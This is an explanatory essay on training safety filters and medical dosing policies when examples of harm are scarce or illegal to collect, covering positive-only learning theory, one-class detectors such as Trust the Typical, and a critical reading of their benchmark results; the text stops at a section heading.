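# Learning safe behaviour without failure examples, and the ethical limits on collecting harmful data

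## Why examples of harm are often missing

Machine learning builds software from examples instead of hand-written rules. The obvious way to build a system that avoids some harm is to collect cases where the harm occurred and cases where it did not, then train a model to tell them apart. For many harms, few or no examples are available, or possessing them is illegal. Researchers in medicine, robotics, content moderation and learning theory have run into this problem, mostly separately, and have found partial substitutes for the missing cases.

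### Two tasks

The first example is a hospital system that recommends doses. Septic shock is a collapse of blood pressure after an infection, and doctors treat it with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, trained a recommender on the records of 3,608 such patients in California, 44% of whom died in hospital. Every hour, it recommends only whether to start a second drug (vasopressin) or hold off. Zou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Realistic CDSS Drug Dosing with End-to-end Recurrent Q-learning for Dual Vasopressor Control*, addressed the doses themselves, for two vasopressors at once. Some dosing systems for other conditions have already reached randomised trials. Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted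 Insulin Management Systems*, found seven trials for insulin. In one, a hospital system controlled blood sugar no worse than senior endocrinologists did over five days, and the physicians adopted 98.9% of its recommendations.

The other task is to filter out hateful text before it reaches a reader. Slurs are the easier part to catch. *Aligning Implied Statements for Implicit Hate Speech Generalizability* (2026) recommends checking in particular whether the filter flags harmless mentions of an identity or misses hate that the writer only implies.

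### Classifiers, policies and their errors

The filter is a classifier, a function that labels each input, here as "hateful" or "safe", usually by computing a score and comparing it with a threshold. The dosing system is a policy, a rule that picks an action in each situation. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018), an early treatment of dosing in sepsis, the situation is a summary of the patient's history and the action is an amount of fluid and of vasopressor, each divided into five levels. A policy's mistake changes the situations it faces next, whereas a classifier's mistake mostly affects a single input. A wrong dose this hour alters the patient's blood pressure in the next hour, and the system then has to choose again from a worse position.

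Suppose moderators check the filter's verdicts on 10,000 messages and get these (invented) counts:

| | Filter flags it | Filter lets it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe messages | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Hateful messages | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The false-alarm rate is the share of safe messages that the filter flags, here 198 out of 9,900, or 2%. The miss rate is the share of harmful messages that it lets through, here 20 out of 100, or 20%. A low false-alarm rate can still mean that most flags are wrong. In this example, 198 of the filter's 278 flags, about 71%, are on harmless messages, because harmless messages are so much more common.

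Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so researchers often report a measure that does not depend on the threshold. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a detector scores a random harmful case above a random safe one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. For example, if two hateful messages score 0.9 and 0.4, and three safe ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the hateful message scores higher in five of the six pairs of one hateful and one safe message. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83.

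Without the harmful examples in the bottom row of the table, the developer can still compute the false-alarm rate, but the miss rate and the AUROC are undefined. A filter that flags nothing would look excellent because it raises no false alarms.

Much of the literature calls one of the two classes "positive", but which class that is varies between papers. In *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples* (Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis, 2025), a positive case in medicine is a confirmed illness. Two robotics papers use the word in opposite senses. *Skill-based Safe Reinforcement Learning with Risk Planning* (2025) refers to "positive unsafe examples", while in *LATMOS* (Zhan, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a method for teaching robots the structure of a task, "positive demonstrations" are runs in which everything went right. Plainer terms are *safe example*, for a recorded input, output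 or action known to be acceptable, and *harmful example* (or failure example), for one known to be harmful or to have led to harm. Training data is *one-sided* when it has labelled examples of only one class, usually the safe one.

### Four reasons, four remedies

Sometimes **the failure has not happened yet**. A new dosing system has no record of its own mistakes, and good care keeps later mistakes rare. Rodrigues and colleagues found no increase in severe hypoglycaemia (dangerously low blood sugar) across the seven insulin trials. This is good for the patients but leaves developers with little failure data to learn from, especially as one of the trials had only six participants.

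The remaining option is to wait for failures to happen and record them. *SafeMIL* (2025) relies on this approach, noting that unsafe runs are "often naturally collected" during ordinary operation. Its example is a driving archive with a few labelled cases of running red lights or passing too close to other vehicles, and a large amount of unsorted human driving. Waiting is tolerable only if people can survive the first failures and someone records them. It also yields only the failures that happened to occur. *OSIL* (2026), which learns from similar records, acknowledges that an agent may not learn to avoid a bad behaviour that is missing from the data.

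In other cases the failure would be easy to produce, but producing it would injure someone. A hospital may not overdose patients to give a model examples of overdoses. Zhan and colleagues give the same reason for assuming that they have no failed runs of a robot assisting in a hospital. In such cases the developer can simulate the failure. *Precision Dosing in Presence of Multiobjective Therapies* (De Carlo, Tosca and Magni, 2025) derived a dosing rule for givinostat, a drug against a chronic disease in which the body makes too many blood cells. It used a mathematical model of the drug's effect on three blood measurements, so bad doses could be tested without harming patients. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019) generated imaginary runs and had a person label steps from them. In a simple navigation game, the resulting model identified every unsafe state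 in the test data, although the agent had not visited one during training.

Zhan and colleagues use a cruder form of simulation. They copy a correct run up to some point, fill in the rest with random observations, and label that remainder as failure. This works if nearly every random continuation is a failure, which is plausible for video of a robot at work. It seems less useful for dosing, where the mistakes that matter are often close to the right dose. Even a carefully built set of failures leaves some out. *Reinforcing End-to-End Autonomous Driving Safety via Negative-Aware Planning* (2026) trains on near-expert driving failures from a fixed set of candidate paths, and acknowledges that rare manoeuvres outside the set give the model no direct training signal. Similarly, if the equations for a simulated patient omit a drug interaction, the policy cannot learn about it from them.

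**Holding the data may be a crime.** The main case is child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which is illegal to make or possess in most countries. Developers cannot wait for real examples and record them, because the record is itself illegal, and the ban on making such images also rules out simulation. They are left with stand-in tasks, which are harmless tasks they think need the same ability as the harmful one. For instance, a developer could measure how well a detector estimates age in ordinary photographs and, separately, how well it recognises legal adult pornography. However, the developer cannot run the comparison that would show whether good results on these tasks carry over to detecting CSAM.

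Hateful text is plentiful, and in many places a researcher may lawfully keep it. But text that someone has read and labelled is scarce, and **making or labelling it hurts the people who do the work**. Readers of a paper can also be affected, so *Aligning Implied Statements for Implicit Hate Speech Generalizability* warns them about secondary exposure, keeps its excerpts short, and redacts slurs and identity terms where the linguistic point is clear without them. The remedy for workers is to show them less of the text and support them more. Harmful examples can still be obtained this way, but particular people are harmed in the process, so somebody has to decide whether the examples justify that harm.

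A single project can face several of these obstacles. The dosing system has the first two. The hate filter mostly has the problem of harm to workers, but when a new coded insult appears, it also has no examples yet, and the only way to get real ones is to wait. It is important to identify the right obstacle because a remedy for the wrong one may achieve nothing. For example, simulating hateful text with a language model does not spare workers if a person must still read every line to check the label.

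No remedy for missing examples of harm produces a complete set of them. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant, whom Lee and colleagues quote, remarked in the 1980s that one can reasonably discuss how the attributes of elephants are distributed, but might prefer not to discuss those of non-elephants. Harm is somewhat like the non-elephants, since there may be only a few acceptable doses for a patient at a given hour but very many ways to treat the patient badly.

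### Why good decisions do not mark the bad ones

More examples of success do not make up for missing examples of failure. Suppose a developer trains the dosing system to copy excellent physicians, using a very large archive of the doses they gave. The archive omits the doses they considered and rejected, and their reasons. Since it contains neither lethal doses nor merely unfashionable ones, the system cannot learn from it to tell them apart.

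The way developers describe actions can make the shortage of harmful examples worse. In the 2018 sepsis study, the five levels for each treatment are zero and the four quartiles of what physicians had prescribed, so a tenfold overdose would fall into the same top level as an ordinary high dose. *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) states the general point mathematically: samples from one class identify points that must carry that class's label, but "give no information about the negative region". Any conclusion a learner draws about that region has to come from an assumption.

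*Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning* (Zhou and Li, 2017) describes a small example in which an agent crosses an 8 by 8 grid from one corner to the opposite one. Some cells are unsafe, and on each step the agent has a 20% chance of moving at random instead of where it chose to go. The expert's policy is the best one for the true rewards, but because of the random moves it still enters an unsafe cell within 64 steps 24.6% of the time. The learner received 10,000 of the expert's runs, all of which reached the goal without entering an unsafe cell. From these it estimated each cell's reward and derived its own policy.

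That policy entered an unsafe cell 82.6% of the time. The learner had inferred where the goal was but assigned the unsafe cells about the same value as their neighbours, so the policy had no incentive to avoid them. The expert's unlucky runs would have shown the difference, but they were left out. A hospital archive containing only patients who recovered would have the same gap.

The 82.6% figure comes from a toy problem and isn't a forecast for a hospital ward, but the fix is still informative. Zhou and Li added a model checker, a program that calculates the probability of reaching an unsafe cell and produces example paths that get there. When they trained a new policy with these computed failures and required its risk to be at most 20%, its risk was 19.0%. With a limit of 5%, it was 4.2%. The examples were produced without any agent having to fail, though someone had to specify which cells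 were unsafe.

Imitation can also go wrong when a model copies its demonstrations inaccurately. In *ActSafeGuard*, Ma, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained two robot models on demonstrations that all stayed within set position limits, but the models stayed within them on only 51% and 23% of their steps.

Kalimouttou and colleagues trained their system using outcomes rather than imitation, scoring each hour by a weighted mix of death in hospital, blood pressure, organ failure, blood lactate and the dose of the first drug. In the external hospitals, the resulting rule would have started vasopressin in 87% of patients, whereas clinicians did so in 31%. Copying clinicians alone would have provided no basis for this departure from ordinary practice.

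However, outcomes don't reliably show which decisions were bad. A patient can die after a correct dose, and sicker patients receive more drugs and die more often. After statistical adjustment, the odds of death were lower when care matched the rule (an odds ratio of 0.81), but the result was no longer statistically significant when the researchers used two-hour steps or weighted the parts of the score equally. The rule may well be an improvement, but nobody had tested it prospectively on patients, and the records alone are not enough to establish that it is.

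Agreement with physicians does not prove that a system is safe. *Reinforcement Learning for Intraoperative Hypotension Management* describes a system, trained on 34,186 operations, that recommends fluids and vasopressors. Its recommendations are distributed much like the physicians' own choices, which is reassuring about everyday doses but gives no evidence about doses that neither the physicians nor the system chose.

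Research on language models hints at how much a system loses by learning without examples of failure. These models are given outputs labelled as bad only in the last stage of training. *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025) found that during a critical phase, an additional negative example can improve accuracy ten times as much as an additional positive one (here, a good answer). The study measured accuracy, not safety, so the figure does not transfer directly to a dosing system. It does suggest that a few well-chosen failures could be very valuable, which makes collecting them tempting.

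### The order of the decisions

Builders should begin with methods that put nobody at risk. They should first work out what they can learn from the safe examples they already have, and under which assumptions. For a filter, they should then build a detector from those examples and unlabelled data, which is a mix of safe and harmful records that nobody has marked as either. For a policy, they should train on successful demonstrations and take the missing limits from another source, as Zhou and Li did with their list of unsafe cells.

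If that is not enough, the builder turns to records of past harm, such as patient outcomes or logged incidents, because using them does not repeat the injury. It makes sense to consider collecting harmful data on purpose only after that, and to decide at the same time how to protect the people who would write or label it. The builder must then choose how to use any harmful data in training, since a model that has been trained on harm may become better at producing it. Next, the builder tests the model, using stand-ins where the real thing is forbidden, and finally estimates the risk that remains when no test has produced a failure.

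## Check what safe examples alone can settle

Collecting more safe examples eventually helps with some questions about safety but is never enough for others. Learning theorists have worked out which questions are which in an idealised game that Mark Gold introduced in 1967 and Dana Angluin analysed in 1980.

*Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) describes a game with a possibly infinite list of candidate rules, each of which is a set of acceptable items. An opponent secretly picks one rule and presents items that satisfy it, one at a time and in any order. The opponent may repeat items but must eventually present every acceptable one. The learner can check whether any item satisfies any candidate rule, but it cannot ask which rule is the secret one, never sees an unacceptable item and gets no feedback on its answers. It succeeds "in the limit" if all its answers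 are correct after some finite number of steps, even if it cannot tell when it has reached that point.

Gold and Angluin studied identification, where the learner has to name the secret rule. Kleinberg and Mullainathan added generation, where it has to produce an acceptable item that it has not yet seen. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, added detection, where the learner has to decide whether everything another system can output is acceptable. Their rule is the set of true statements, but the mathematics is the same for the set of safe outputs.

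### One example, three answers

Suppose the outputs are integers. The candidate rules for which outputs are safe are "every integer from 0 upward", "every integer from −1 upward", "every integer from −2 upward" and so on, plus "every integer". Every rule except the last sets a floor below which outputs are harmful.

Generation is easy. The learner outputs a positive number larger than any it has seen, which is acceptable under every candidate.

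Kleinberg and Mullainathan adapt an argument from earlier work to show that identification is impossible. The opponent reads out 0, 1, 2 and so on until the learner guesses "from 0 upward". If the learner never guesses this, the opponent carries on for ever, and the learner has failed because that was the rule. If the learner does guess it, the opponent reads out −1 and some more positive numbers until the learner guesses "from −1 upward", then reads out −2, and so on. If this never stops, the opponent has read out every integer, so the rule was "every integer", but the learner has guessed something else infinitely often.

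Detection fails for the same reason. Suppose an auditor has to judge a system that emits all integers. The system is safe only if the safe integers have no floor. Whenever the examples look like "from −n upward", the auditor must at some point answer "unsafe", or it would be wrong if −n were the floor. The opponent then adds −n−1 to the examples. If this repeats forever, there is no floor, and the auditor has called a safe system unsafe infinitely often. An auditor that always answers "safe" also fails, because it is wrong whenever there is a floor.

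A single example can prove that a system is unsafe, but not that it is safe. If someone labels −5 as harmful, the auditor knows the system is unsafe, because it emits −5. The label also leaves only five possible floors, from 0 down to −4, and the learner can find the right one by guessing the lowest number it has seen.

Judging one item at a time is a different problem. A filter could block everything that has not yet appeared among the safe examples. It would eventually classify each item correctly, because every safe item appears among them at some point. But it would always be blocking infinitely many safe items, so it would be useless for text, where almost every message is new.

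### Angluin's condition, and why auditing is no easier

Angluin worked out which lists of candidates allow identification. *Safe Language Generation in the Limit* (Anastasopoulos, Ateniese and Kornaropoulos, 2026) gives a version of the condition in which every candidate L must have a finite set T of its own items, usually called a tell-tale, such that no candidate containing T is a proper subset of L. Once the learner has seen all of T, the truth cannot be a narrower candidate inside L.

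In the integer example, "from −n upward" has the tell-tale {−n}, since every candidate that contains −n also contains everything above it. "Every integer" has no tell-tale, because any finite set of integers also fits a rule with a floor at the set's lowest member, or at 0 if that member is positive. Including this one candidate makes the whole list impossible to learn from safe examples alone. If the builder can rule out "every integer" on other grounds, the learner succeeds by always guessing the highest floor that still includes every example.

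Few rich lists pass this test. Gold showed that identification fails even for the regular languages, the sets of strings that a very simple kind of machine can produce.

Karbasi and colleagues proved that, for a countable list of candidate rules, detection from safe examples is possible exactly when identification is, even though an audit only has to answer yes or no. One direction of the proof is simple: an auditor with a working identifier takes its current guess at the rule and checks more and more items for one that the system can emit but the guessed rule forbids.

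In the other direction, the learner uses an auditor to identify the rule, treating each candidate as the system to be audited. The safe examples eventually eliminate any candidate that leaves out a safe item, but they can't eliminate one that includes every safe item and some harmful ones. The auditor rejects those candidates because, treated as systems, they output harmful items. Eventually the first candidate on the list to pass both checks is the right one.

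Karbasi and colleagues also proved that labelled errors make detection possible for every countable list. The auditor answers "safe" until it meets an item that is labelled harmful and that the system can produce, then answers "unsafe" from then on. They see this as theoretical support for training methods that use human feedback. But the theorem assumes that every possible item eventually arrives with a correct label, while a builder could hope to record only a handful of failures. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many harmful examples are needed, and whether detection would still be possible if some labels were wrong.

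### Producing safe outputs without knowing the rule

Generation is much easier than either of the other tasks. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that a single algorithm generates in the limit for every countable list of infinite sets. *Why Code, Why Now* (2026) explains that identification requires the complete boundary of the rule, whereas a generator only has to stay within some infinite safe subset.

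The obvious method is to adopt the first candidate on the list that fits the examples and to output items from it. This fails if that candidate is wider than the truth, since no safe example will ever contradict it. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm avoids the trap by moving towards narrower candidates:

1. At step t, it takes the first t candidates and discards those that an example has contradicted.
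2. Among the rest, it looks for "critical" candidates, meaning those that lie inside every surviving candidate earlier on the list. The critical candidates form a chain, each inside the one before.
3. It outputs a new item from the last candidate in the chain, which is the narrowest.

The secret rule eventually joins the chain for good. Only finitely many candidates come before it on the list, and an example eventually contradicts each one that does not contain it. From then on, the last candidate in the chain is either the secret rule or a subset of it, so every output is acceptable. (The full algorithm compares finite portions of the candidates, since no program can compare two infinite sets item by item.)

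The first of two drawbacks is that the algorithm may lose breadth, drawing its outputs from a smaller and smaller share of what the rule allows. A dosing system might keep to a few cautious doses and never give the higher ones that some patients need. Karbasi and colleagues report that later work found generation with breadth to be harder, and in some cases as hard as identification.

The second drawback is that the learner may produce any finite number of unacceptable outputs before it stops producing them, and nothing indicates when it has stopped. Kleinberg and Mullainathan show that this problem can be avoided when the list of candidates is finite. After a certain number of distinct examples, which depends only on the list, the learner can generate correctly from then on.

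No fixed number of examples guarantees identification, even with two candidates. Suppose the rule is either "all strings" or "all strings of even length". After a million strings of even length, the next could still be odd. The learner can guess "even length" until an odd string appears, then switch to "all strings". This strategy is right in the limit, but while every string has even length, the learner can't confirm that its guess is correct.

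### When acceptable outputs can also be harmful

An answer can be fluent and relevant but still dangerous, whereas so far an output counted as harmful only if it broke the rule. Anastasopoulos and colleagues model this with two secret sets, K for the outputs that fit the task and H for the harmful outputs, which may overlap. The opponent reads out items from both sets and says which set each comes from. The learner has to output unseen items that are in K but not in H. If K has only finitely many items outside H, or none, the learner has to output a "no safe output" symbol. An item from K is therefore not yet a safe example, because the opponent may later read out the same item from H.

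Even with access to harmful examples, this is impossible in general. Suppose K is every integer and the learner knows this. The harmful set H is either all integers from −n upward, for some n, or every integer. As long as H appears to have a lowest number, the integers below it appear safe, so the learner must eventually output one. The opponent then presents a lower harmful number, and the process repeats. If this continues forever, H is every integer and the right answer was "no safe output", but the learner has produced outputs infinitely often.

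This example is difficult only because the learner must stop when nothing is safe. If any output counted as correct in that case, the learner could always choose a number just below the lowest it had seen. For a deployed system, stopping corresponds to refusing when every available answer would do harm.

Anastasopoulos and colleagues make the more general claim that safe generation is at least as hard as identification. They argue that a safe generator would reveal which candidates lie inside which others, and that the learner could then always guess the narrowest one left. The proof seems to have a gap. In the integer example, the learner can already tell which rules lie inside which, but identification is still impossible because there is always a narrower candidate. The example with K and H still shows, without this argument, that safe generation is impossible in general.

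They also show what would make the task tractable:

- **Every possible pair leaves infinitely many safe items.** Whichever K and H are the true ones, the learner never has to stop. It takes a narrow candidate for K and a wide one for H, and outputs something from the first that is outside the second.
- **The overlap between K and H is finite.** The opponent eventually reads out every item in the overlap. After that, any unseen item from K is safe.
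- **The learner can identify both K and H, and can also find out whether one set lies entirely inside another.** Neither ability is enough without the other, and no program can answer the second question for all infinite sets.

Anastasopoulos and colleagues conclude that safety is achievable when it is defined narrowly, but that an overly broad definition of harm can make the task intractable. Their example of an easy case is a ban on all strings that contain the word "bomb". A proof that a system meets this definition would not show that the definition is right, since the ban would block news reports and let through dangerous instructions that use other words.

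### With a finite number of examples

A real project has a fixed number of examples and can usually tolerate a small error rate. Balas Natarajan studied this version of the problem in 1987. As Lee and colleagues define it, the learner receives random cases from only one class, here the safe one. Its rule must make few errors across all the cases that occur in use, including harmful ones absent from its training examples.

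Safe examples alone are sometimes enough to learn safe behaviour. Suppose a drug is safe up to an unknown limit, and the learner permits doses up to the largest safe one it has seen. It never permits a harmful dose. After 300 safe examples, the chance that it blocks more than 1% of safe doses is about 5% (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05).

With two drugs, learning the safe limit from safe examples alone can become impossible. Suppose a combination is safe if a weighted sum of the two doses stays below a limit, but nobody knows the weights. On a chart of the two doses, the safe combinations lie on one side of a straight line, a region called a halfspace. The recorded combinations may fill a region whose edge consists of many short straight segments. Any of these segments could lie along the true line, with the harmful cases just beyond it. To be right in every case, the learner has to trace all the segments.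 There can be any number of segments, so no fixed number of examples is enough. Lee and colleagues prove that no algorithm can overcome this, even when at least half of all cases are safe.

In general, safe examples are enough only if the overlap of rules of the same kind stops getting more complex as more rules are added. Complexity here means the VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that rules of a given kind can label in every possible way. The overlap of several upper limits on one drug is just another upper limit, so its complexity doesn't grow, whereas the overlap of more and more halfspaces is a polygon with more and more sides.

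Outside knowledge can make a problem learnable. If a pharmacologist supplies the two weights in the two-drug problem, the only unknown left is the limit on the weighted sum, which can be learned from safe examples.

Lee and colleagues look for a weaker kind of outside help. They assume that the learner can also draw unlabelled cases from a reference distribution R, which need not match the true distribution P of cases in use. It only has to satisfy, for every set of cases S,

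P(S) ≤ (1/σ) · R(S)^(1/q),

where σ is a known number between 0 and 1, and q is a known number of at least 1. This means that no kind of case can be common in use and nearly absent from the reference. For example, if half of the reference is real data and the other half is junk, the condition holds with σ = 1/2 and q = 1.

Under this assumption, every kind of rule with a finite VC dimension becomes learnable from safe examples, including halfspaces. If V is that dimension, ε the tolerated error and δ the tolerated chance of failure, the number of examples that suffices is, up to logarithmic factors,

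(V + log(1/δ)) / (εσ)^(2q).

Lee and colleagues show that the usual shortcut, treating all the reference cases as harmful and minimising the errors, can fail when the reference differs from the real data. Their method searches for the rule that accepts almost all the safe examples and as few reference cases as possible. It then repeats the search on the region where the previous rule may be poor, and accepts only what all the resulting rules accept. The result concerns the number of examples needed, and the method can still require a great deal of computation.

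The assumption is weaker than knowing the real distribution, but it is still hard to meet. The inequality covers harmful cases too, so if harm occurs in use, the reference must contain similar cases, though nobody has to label them. For CSAM, the builder is not allowed to hold the obvious reference sample. For doses, the builder can harmlessly draw random combinations on paper, but with many variables, realistic combinations become rare and σ becomes tiny. With q = 1, reducing σ from 1/2 to 1/100 multiplies the number of examples in the bound by 2,500.

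### What the limits mean for real systems

The impossibility results show that no method works for every rule on a list. They do not show that a particular filter or dosing system will fail, and a builder who can shorten the list may escape them. Karbasi and colleagues say that their results also hold when examples arrive at random, so the results do not depend on a hostile opponent. Their model makes the auditor's job easier than it really is by assuming that the training data contain no errors and that every statement is clearly right or wrong. It also assumes unlimited computing power, so where detection fails in the model, better hardware would not help.

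The same simplifications weaken the positive results. A guarantee in the limit allows a system to do harm for any finite length of time before it becomes safe. Anastasopoulos and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Arenas and colleagues that even simple classes of languages may require more examples than any computable bound before generation is correct. A proof that generation is possible is therefore no evidence that a model is safe after the training it has had.

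Each of the following assumptions can stand in for some of the missing harmful examples.

| Assumption | What it makes possible | Question to ask before relying on it |
|---|---|---|
| The system may ignore most safe outputs | Generation from a narrow safe core | Who goes without if the system never uses the rest? |
| Every candidate rule has a tell-tale | Identification and auditing in the limit | Is "there is no limit" still among the candidates? |
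| Overlaps of the possible rules stay simple | Learning from a fixed number of safe examples | Do the limits on different variables interact? |
| An expert knows part of the rule | A smaller problem, such as one limit instead of a line | What evidence of past harm does the expert's knowledge rest on? |
| A reference sample covers whatever will occur in use | Learning any rule of finite VC dimension | Does it include the rare harms, and may the builder hold it? |
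| Harm has a narrow definition that always leaves infinitely many safe outputs | Safe generation in the limit, given examples of both kinds | Which harms does the definition miss? |

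## Build a detector from safe and unlabelled examples

Safe examples do not show where harm begins, so a builder who has nothing else must make an assumption about harm, usually that it looks different from safe behaviour. A one-class detector is fitted only to safe examples and flags whatever looks unlike them. It is the natural first attempt because nobody has to collect, read or label a harmful case to build it. Often the builder also has unlabelled records from real use, a few of them harmful. Positive-unlabelled learning, which trains a classifier on one labelled class plus unlabelled data, can then find some kinds of harm that look fairly ordinary, although it needs its own assumptions.

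### Measuring how unusual something is

A one-class detector for text starts with an encoder, a neural network that turns each text into a long list of numbers (an embedding) so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The detector treats each list as a point in space and measures how far a new text's point lies from those of the safe texts.

Plain distance from the average safe point is a crude measure, because it ignores which numbers normally rise and fall together. The Mahalanobis distance takes this into account:

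d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here μ is the average safe point and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much each number varies and how strongly each pair varies together. Suppose a hospital's safe records list the doses of two drugs, each measured in standard deviations from its average, and the doses have a correlation of 0.9 because sicker patients get more of both. A patient whose doses are both one standard deviation above average has a Mahalanobis distance of about 1.0. If one dose is one standard deviation above average and the other is one below, the distance is about 4.5, although each dose is just as close to its own average.

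A density score estimates how closely the safe points are packed around a new point. For example, a Gaussian mixture model describes the safe data as several overlapping bell-shaped clouds, and a point is suspicious if all the clouds are thin there. This suits safe data that fall into separate groups, such as recipes and computer code, because the average of those groups lies where there is no real text.

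The one-class support vector machine, which Schölkopf and colleagues introduced in 1999, draws a boundary without estimating the density. It usually measures the similarity of two points as k(x, y) = exp(−γ‖x − y‖²), which is 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The score of a new point x is

f(x) = α₁k(x₁, x) + α₂k(x₂, x) + … + αₙk(xₙ, x) − ρ,

where x₁ to xₙ are the safe examples, and the detector flags x if the score is negative. Training chooses the weights α and the offset ρ. Most weights come out as zero, so only the examples on or outside the boundary affect the score.

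The builder chooses two settings, ν and γ. The first caps the share of training examples that may fall outside the boundary, so with ν = 0.05 and 10,000 safe examples, at most 500 do. The second controls how tightly the boundary fits. A large γ produces small, separate regions around individual examples, while a small γ produces one loose region around all of them. The builder can't tell from the safe examples alone which boundary is right, because both contain nearly all of them.

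If the embeddings of safe texts have 1,024 independent coordinates, each with a standard deviation of 1, almost all of them lie about 32 units from the average, give or take one or two. They form a thin shell around an almost empty centre. In *Trust the Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in the embeddings of 10,000 safe prompts. A text at the exact centre would be unusual, even though a bell-shaped density is highest there, so they look for texts that are typical of the safe set, which need not be the ones with the highest density.

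### Trust the Typical, step by step

The system that Ganguly and colleagues built on this idea filters the prompts that people send to a language model, and the model's replies. It works as follows:

1. The builder collects about 40,000 safe prompts, in equal parts from Alpaca, Dolly and OpenAssistant, three public collections of instructions and answers for training chatbots.
2. Three different encoders embed every prompt. The system scales each embedding to length 1, so that only its direction matters.
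3. Around each safe prompt, the system draws a ball that just reaches its k-th nearest safe neighbour. Around each text under test, it draws a ball that just reaches the k-th nearest of the other texts under test.
4. For each encoder, it computes four features of the new text. *Precision* is 1 if the text falls inside at least one safe prompt's ball, and 0 otherwise. *Density* reflects how many of those balls contain it. *Recall* is the share of safe prompts that fall inside the new text's own ball, and *coverage* is 1 if there is at least one.
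5. Each text now has twelve numbers. A Gaussian mixture or a one-class support vector machine, fitted to the numbers of safe prompts, turns them into a single score.

To see why recall is informative, suppose there are 1,000 texts under test and k is 5. The ball around a new text then holds about 0.5% of the texts under test. If the texts under test resemble the safe prompts, the ball should also hold about 0.5% of the safe prompts. It will hold a smaller share if the new text lies where the texts under test are crowded and safe prompts are rare.

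Ganguly and colleagues mainly report the false-alarm rate at 95% detection, which is the share of safe items the detector flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the harmful items. A builder without harmful examples could not set the threshold this way. The table gives the range of this rate across the two versions of the last step, and the lowest rate among the other systems compared. Perspective API is a commercial service that scores comments for toxicity, and PolyGuard is a safety model trained on labelled harm.

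| Benchmark | Harmful items | False-alarm rate | AUROC | Lowest rate among other systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval | Offensive social media posts | 2.0–2.5% | 0.99 | 51.7% (Perspective API) |
| Davidson | Hateful and offensive tweets | 3.5–3.7% | 0.99 | 10.7% (Perspective API) |
| Civil Comments | Toxic comments on news sites | 17–21% | 0.92–0.97 | 14.1% (Perspective API) |
| AdvBench | Harmful instructions | 16–17% | 0.96–0.97 | 66.5% (PolyGuard) |
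| BeaverTails | Harmful requests | 78–88% | 0.61–0.73 | 72.7% (PolyGuard) |
| XSTest | Short, plainly worded questions | 81–88% | 0.58–0.68 | 73.8% (Perspective API) |

The OffensEval result is very good, but Ganguly and colleagues overstate the lead. They report a 37-fold reduction over the best competitor, which they take to be a model with a rate of 75.2%. Against Perspective API, which is in the same table, the reduction is about 26-fold. On Davidson the reduction is threefold, and on Civil Comments Perspective API has the lower rate.

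The low rates also depend heavily on step 3. When Ganguly and colleagues removed recall and coverage, the false-alarm rate on four benchmarks rose from 0.1–1.6% to 21–35%. These two features use neighbours from the batch under test, so a text's score depends on which other texts the system checks at the same time. In live traffic, a hateful message would arrive among mostly harmless ones, so its score might differ from its score in a batch with many hateful messages.

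### Harm, or just unfamiliar text?

The same detector has a false-alarm rate of 2% on one benchmark and 88% on another. This is probably because it mostly detects unfamiliar kinds of text, and harmful text is only sometimes unfamiliar.

The way the tests were built makes this plausible. Each test takes its harmful items from a harm benchmark and its safe items from held-out parts of the three instruction collections. On OffensEval, the detector therefore has to separate offensive social media posts from harmless instructions, and it could do this perfectly by telling posts from instructions, without any information about what is offensive. On XSTest and BeaverTails, the harmful items are themselves questions and requests, so the detector can't use this shortcut, and it loses most of its performance.

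In one test, Ganguly and colleagues took both safe and harmful text from the Anthropic HH-RLHF data, in which people compared pairs of chatbot replies. They treated the preferred replies as safe and the rejected ones as harmful, and no method did much better than chance. They blame the data, since the preferred replies also contain profanity and the two replies in a pair are often nearly identical. Their explanation is reasonable, and a rejected reply may not even be harmful. But a moderator faces much the same problem when two messages differ by one word.

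The results in other languages also fit the explanation that the detector picks out unfamiliar text. A detector fitted to English prompts had an AUROC of about 0.98 on toxic text in each of 14 languages. Ganguly and colleagues conclude that harmful text has the same geometric pattern in every language. But if the safe test items were English instructions, a detector of unfamiliar text would also do well on toxic Hindi. Testing the detector on harmless Hindi would distinguish the two explanations.

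If the detector were picking up harm itself, the choice of encoder should matter less. In a rerun with larger encoders (4 and 8 billion parameters), the detector's false-alarm rate on OffensEval was between 28% and 41%. Ganguly and colleagues point out that this is still far better than other one-class methods, but a builder could not have predicted from safe examples which encoder would give a rate of 2%.

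Some evidence points the other way. The detector handles AdvBench, a set of harmful instructions, fairly well, though these instructions may share a style of their own. Stronger evidence comes from 46 harmful requests disguised as ordinary study questions. Although they were meant to look typical, the detector separated them from 250 safe prompts with an AUROC of 0.98. Their shared style might also explain this result, and testing the detector on harmless study questions in the same style would show whether it does.

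The 4.35% reported as the false-alarm rate in that experiment may be a miss rate, the share of disguised requests that got through when the detector accepted 95% of safe prompts. The figure matches 2 out of 46, but no whole number out of 250. If the main tables follow the same convention, the OffensEval figure would mean that 2.0% of offensive posts got through at a 5% false-alarm rate, which would be a different claim but about as impressive.

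On balance, unfamiliarity seems to explain most of the pattern. A builder could easily check this by running the detector on harmless text from sources outside the training data. The closest of Ganguly and colleagues' benchmarks to this test is OR-Bench, which is meant to reveal excessive refusals of harmless prompts that look risky. The two versions of the detector had false-alarm rates of 22% and 25% on it, compared with 14.8% for a version of Llama Guard, a filter trained on examples of harm.

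### Local sparsity, and how many labels it uses

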